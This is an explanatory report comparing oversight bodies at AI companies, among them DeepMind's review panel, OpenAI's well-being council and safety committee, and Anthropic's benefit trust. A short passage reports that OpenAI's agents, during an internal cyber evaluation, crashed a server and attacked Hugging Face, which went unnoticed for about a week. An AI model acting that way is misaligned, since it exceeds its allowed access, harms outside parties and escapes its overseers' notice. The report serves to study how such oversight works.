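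Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google and said Google's size would help the app reach more patients. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the review panel.

The panel had publicly warned of the problem in advance but couldn't prevent it. Data law and the hospitals' contracts still protected patients. But the voluntary promises had depended on DeepMind's word, and the panel that was supposed to check them every year no longer existed.

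Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that some panel members had questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations. DeepMind had described their access as unrestricted. Both accounts could be true if DeepMind never refused the reviewers a document but they didn't know which ones to ask for.

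### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. The company chose the members, who mostly study mental health, child development or how people use technology. The council had eight members at launch, according to *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* in Becker's Behavioral Health. By June 2026, OpenAI's own page listed six and gave no reason for the change.

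OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a council that advises the company, asks it questions and helps define healthy use of AI. It promises regular meetings but mentions no right for the council to see internal documents or publish findings. It also states that OpenAI remains responsible for its own decisions.

OpenAI says that before the council's formal launch, some of its members helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. The council also contributed to a feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to alert in a crisis, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*. OpenAI also credits several outside organisations and a network of more than 260 physicians for that feature, so it's impossible to tell how much the council added.

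The council had less success when it opposed something OpenAI wanted to do. Within hours of the council's launch, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

Council members expressed strong reservations about the plan, which became known as adult mode. In January 2026 they learned that OpenAI was going ahead anyway. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, reports that the members were unanimous and furious. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access adult mode. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI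 risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the meeting.

The worry about children was reasonable. OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. OpenAI had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them.

OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode in early March and put the project on hold indefinitely later that month, saying it first wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. Adult mode still had no launch date in early September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

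OpenAI overrode the council in January, but by the end of March it had done roughly what the council wanted. The council may have contributed to this, but there are several other explanations. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) attributes the hold to objections from staff and investors. Investors saw a lot of risk for little return, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The age-checking system also didn't work well enough, and OpenAI's staff had already identified many of the same dangers as the council.

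In 2024, before the council existed, some OpenAI employees and executives proposed a set of products involving pornography. Other employees objected that the company was already struggling to protect users' mental health, and OpenAI did not go ahead with the products. This earlier case makes it more plausible that staff could have stopped adult mode in 2026 without the council's help.

The council may still have had an indirect effect, mostly after somebody leaked its advice. The Journal published its account after OpenAI postponed the launch but before the indefinite hold. Once public, a unanimous warning from the company's own experts would have given worried employees and investors a stronger argument.

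### Why known cases are a poor guide

Counts of how often companies followed or rejected their boards' advice are unreliable because both the press and the companies give a distorted picture. An angry dispute makes a good news story, while few reporters will hear about a small product change, such as a different button, that followed a meeting. Companies would rather talk about advice they took.

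Suppose that advisory boards object to 100 plans. Companies change 40 of them, but would have changed 30 of those anyway because employees, investors or regulators also objected. The boards therefore changed the outcome for 10 plans. Suppose also that half of the overruled objections reach the press, but only one in twenty of the successful ones does.

| Source of the count | Objections it includes | Share that companies followed |
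|---|---|---|
| Press reports | 32 | 6% |
| Companies' own announcements | 40 | 100% |
| Complete records | 100 | 40% |
| Plans that changed because of a board | 100 | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the same boards could look useless in newspaper coverage and very influential in company announcements. In this example, even complete records would overstate the boards' effect fourfold, because they can't show what the companies would have done without a board.

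Records can also miss some of a board's influence, because a manager who expects the board to object may drop a plan before anyone else hears of it.

Companies can also make a board look influential by asking it only how to carry out decisions they have already made. OpenAI asked experts which parental controls to build first, not whether to build any. That was a sensible use of their knowledge, but their answer could affect only the order and details of the work.

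A comparison of similar companies with and without boards would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one. As with bank examiners, it would be hard to do well because companies often set up boards when they are already in trouble or about to do something controversial.

A single company could more easily test whether its board changes its decisions. It could record its plans before consulting the board, then compare them with what it did afterwards. It could also send the board a random selection of its proposals and see whether those changed more than the rest.

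### Cheap advice or borrowed credibility?

The best argument for advisory boards is that they give a company knowledge and early warnings for very little money. DeepMind budgeted £50,000 for its panel's first year and spent about £59,000. The reviewers were unpaid at first, but some found this unsustainable, so DeepMind agreed to pay each of them £6,157 a year. For nine reviewers, that would bring the annual cost to roughly £115,000, plus extra pay for the chair. A board at that price is worth having if it has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a £1.2 million mistake.

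DeepMind's panel supports this argument well. For that money, the company got a legal opinion, a security review and advice from specialists in how people use medical technology. Months before the Streams team moved to Google, the reviewers also recognized that Alphabet's control of DeepMind was a problem. OpenAI's council gave an early warning too, but it was less useful because the company's staff had already raised many of the same points.

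The most serious criticism of advisory boards is that they give a company credibility without constraining it. OpenAI's council is the clearest example. OpenAI names the council when it announces safety features, so the public hears about the advice OpenAI took. The public learned that the council had unanimously opposed adult mode only because anonymous sources told a newspaper. Someone who read only OpenAI's announcements would reasonably have thought the experts were satisfied.

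The charge is less convincing against DeepMind's panel, which published its criticisms under its members' names, including criticisms DeepMind had not addressed. But DeepMind also gained credibility from the panel. King called it "pioneering oversight" in the same reply in which he put off the question about the business model. The panel ended once the company no longer wanted it.

The two bodies also differ in how well they can substitute for outside verification. DeepMind's reviewers could check some of the company's claims because they could send in a security expert and publish the findings. OpenAI has not publicly given its council a comparable power. The council can advise OpenAI against adult mode, but if OpenAI announced that its age checks now worked, the public would still need someone else to test them.

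## Do boards with formal powers oversee better?

OpenAI's well-being council could object to a product but not stop it. Some other bodies can make binding decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit board appoints the company's directors, and one of its committees can halt the release of a model. A trust elects directors at Anthropic, and Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore a deleted post. But these powers are useful only if the people who hold them learn in time that something is wrong and can bear the consequences of acting.

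### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. Its directors had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On 17 November, the directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but it couldn't make employees or investors accept the decision. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days the board agreed to let Altman return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

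Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

If Toner is right, the directors depended on Altman, whom they were supposed to supervise, for information. They also told employees very little about why they fired him, so employees had little reason to side with them against a popular chief executive. A power to delay a single product would have been easier to use, because nobody would have had to choose between the board and Altman.

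### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI later gave a power of this kind to its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2024, OpenAI said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

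In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let the change go ahead. One requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. Another lets the nonprofit board's safety committee require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, does not sit on the company's board, but Fortune (2025) reports that he can attend all its meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions.

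The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, reported his testimony. The campaign says the public still lacks details of when and why the committee acted, so the delays may all have happened before 2026.

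Even so, this is stronger evidence of influence than there is for the well-being council. The committee's requests for data may be as useful as its formal power, because it can use them to delay a launch without first showing that the model is dangerous.

The Hugging Face attack is a less encouraging case. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later, before the attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these events.

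A power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, because the models were in an internal test. The committee also has a contractual right to approve company actions related to safety and security, and this right might cover such tests. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders can't tell.

The committee's members are part-time directors. The campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, though it may have staff it has not announced. But when a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

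The two boards also overlap almost completely. In September, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so if the nonprofit overruled the company, its directors would mostly be overruling themselves. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a partial remedy. Within a year of the restructuring, at least two directors, including Kolter, must serve only on the nonprofit's board. About two months before that deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director. It had appointed two new directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

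The campaign's members criticise OpenAI but view the rules themselves fairly favourably. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal. The members' main complaint in 2026 was that outsiders could not see whether the committee had the people and information to apply the rules.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

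Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It argues that this status lets directors put the public interest ahead of profit but doesn't make them answer to the public. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees hold a single special share that lets them elect directors. The share carries no right to profits, and the trustees can't sell it. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

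The power of Anthropic's trust is indirect. Trustees can't stop a training run, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss the company's chief executive either. They would have to appoint directors willing to do it.

Before Anthropic's planned share offering, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. But loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported that one of those four seats was vacant in early October. Because the trust had not filled it, the trust's directors did not have a majority. There were three of them and three others, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

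On 26 October, Anthropic filed a new plan for choosing its board with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, its public benefit trust will elect three directors by itself and other shareholders will elect three more. The trust will nominate the seventh, but appointing or removing that director will require the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

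If the trust's three directors want to delay a model and the other three don't, the seventh director decides. If that director sides with the founders, the trustees can't replace that director without the committee's consent. So the outcome may depend on who holds the seventh seat when the dispute begins.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, will sit on the nominating committee, which limits the trust's control. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on this committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust formally controls a majority of its board, so Amodei can join.

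The seven founders will also have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the three shareholder directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required majority grows over time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, though he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

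Some override is justified because the trustees choose their own successors, so without one, a badly run trust could control the company indefinitely. But this override seems to protect the trust better from outside investors than from the founders, whom the trust is supposed to hold to account. Anthropic could fix that by also requiring the consent of most shareholders who are neither founders nor staff.

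The trustees would also need to understand the dangers well enough to act. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined them in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic's board now also has a safety and risk committee. Its two members, both appointed by the trust, are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

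Neither committee member is an AI specialist, so they will need advice from people who are. For example, a director who read only the public version of Anthropic's August risk report would have got the understated account that METR criticised.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission. The warning protects directors who choose safety over profit but doesn't require them to do so.

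### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, and its rulings on individual cases are binding. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) explains that the board's structure protects it fairly well from the company. Meta pays several years of funding in advance into a trust, which funds a separate company that employs the members on contract. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice. In 2023 the board had 22 members and an annual budget of $20 million.

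Anyone who can see a post can check whether Meta has restored it. The board's wider recommendations, such as changing how Meta's filters work, are not binding and are harder to check. The board publishes separate counts of the recommendations that public information shows Meta has carried out and those that Meta says it has carried out but nobody has verified.

Meta's obedience in individual cases is also weak evidence of how an AI company would treat a binding order to delay a model. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring a post, but an AI developer that delays a model could lose its lead over competitors. Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to resist creating a board with binding powers. They add that even a binding contract can't force a company to comply, because the worst legal consequence of ignoring the board is liability for breach of contract.

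### Committees that monitor clinical trials

Data monitoring committees have less formal power than OpenAI's safety committee but much better information. In many clinical trials, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. A separate statistician gives the committee unblinded results, which show how each group is doing. The committee can then recommend that the sponsor stop the trial.

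Suppose 1,000 patients are split equally between a drug and a placebo, and 40 have died. The sponsor sees only the total, which may be no more than it expected. The committee also sees that 28 of the deaths were in the drug group and 12 in the placebo group. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

The sponsor can reject the committee's recommendation to stop, but it would be taking a serious legal and ethical risk. The recommendation carries weight because the committee has seen evidence that the sponsor has not. By contrast, OpenAI's committee can halt a release but relies largely on briefings from OpenAI itself.

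Monitoring committees also usually agree in advance on when to stop a trial, because anyone who checks the results often enough will eventually see something alarming by chance. If a committee checks five times and stops whenever a difference has less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it will stop about 14% of trials in which the drug does nothing. It therefore needs a stricter limit at each check.

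Rules set in advance are also harder to weaken under commercial pressure. OpenAI's safety policy left the safeguards for models with "Critical" capabilities to a later update. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September that OpenAI had designated its Astra model as Critical for cyber capabilities without yet making that update. The committee had no published standard for judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

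AI companies could copy part of the trial system by having outside evaluators send test results straight to a safety committee. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI will do this, but only once. A trial's monitors get results throughout the trial without having to ask the sponsor for them.

### Ethics committees and independent directors

In most universities and hospitals, a research ethics committee can stop a study on people from starting by refusing to approve it. But when researchers have sent the same proposal to several committees, the committees have often disagreed or asked for different changes.

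Simple rates of agreement can hide this inconsistency. If two committees each approve 90% of proposals at random, they will agree 82% of the time, because both approve 81% of proposals and both reject 1%. If real committees with the same approval rate agreed on 90% of proposals, they would be only 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Boards that judge AI models could be just as inconsistent, since they have no settled standard for acceptable risk. A company could test this by having two panels separately judge the same evidence about a model. If the panels often disagreed, approval by one would be weak reassurance. Even if they agreed, both could be wrong because they relied on the same misleading evidence.

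Research on independent directors is no more encouraging. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have generally found only a weak link between the share of independent directors on a board and the company's financial performance. Even a correlation of 0.1 would mean that board independence accounted for only 1% of the variation in performance between companies.

This suggests that choosing directors with no ties to the company won't achieve much by itself. An independent director who reads only what management provides may reach the same conclusions as management. But it doesn't show that independent directors are useless. As with advisory boards, companies may appoint more of them when already in trouble. Profit is also a poor measure for an AI safety board, whose best decision might be an expensive delay.

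### Designing a board that can act

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They don't recommend a single design, and they see such a board as an extra layer of defence. They also suggest that a company could let its ethics board appoint some of the company's directors, much as Anthropic's trust does.

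How the board gets information seems to be the most important choice in the cases above. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold or misrepresent facts, deliberately or not, or bury them in long documents. They think the most objective information will probably come from the company's internal auditors and outside assessors.

To prevent harm from a serious fault, a board has to learn about it, have the power to act and be willing to use that power. As an invented example, suppose a board learns about 40% of serious faults, has power over 80% of those and is willing to act on 90% of the faults it has power over. It then prevents harm from about 29% of all serious faults. Giving it power over every fault it learns about would raise this to 36%, while doubling the share it learns about would raise it to 58%. Whatever its powers, a board cannot act on faults it doesn't learn about.

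Honest managers can't solve this problem alone, because they can't report what they haven't noticed. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and realised it only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If managers had told the committee everything they knew during that week, the committee still wouldn't have learned about it.

The bodies compare as follows.

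| Body | Source of information | Power to stop | Tenure and money | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Mainly management | Could dismiss the chief executive | Most who voted for the dismissal soon left | Gave few reasons for the dismissal |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Company briefings, and some evaluators' findings | Can halt releases; power over internal tests unclear | Part-time directors with no known staff | Little; the two delays emerged in court |
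| Anthropic's trust | Unclear | Indirect, through the directors it elects | Trustees choose successors, but shareholders can change the terms | Trust agreement was not public in early October |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Partly Meta | Binding rulings on individual posts | Three-year terms and funding in advance | Rulings, recommendations and counts of those adopted |
| Trial monitoring committee | Unblinded results from a separate statistician | Can only recommend | The sponsor usually pays | Usually nothing until the trial ends |

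Secure tenure and funding make a board more willing to act. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company be able to remove members only for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for a decision they made. Funding the board several years in advance also stops the company from cutting the budget after an unwelcome ruling.

A board without legal power can still have influence if its members publicly announce their objections or resign in protest. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned publicly after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. But members can resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with fewer internal critics.

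A regular public record would be more useful. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require it to publish an annual report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to explain when and how the committee has delayed models. OpenAI could also state how many releases the committee reviewed and whether the committee had its own staff, without helping competitors build a better model.
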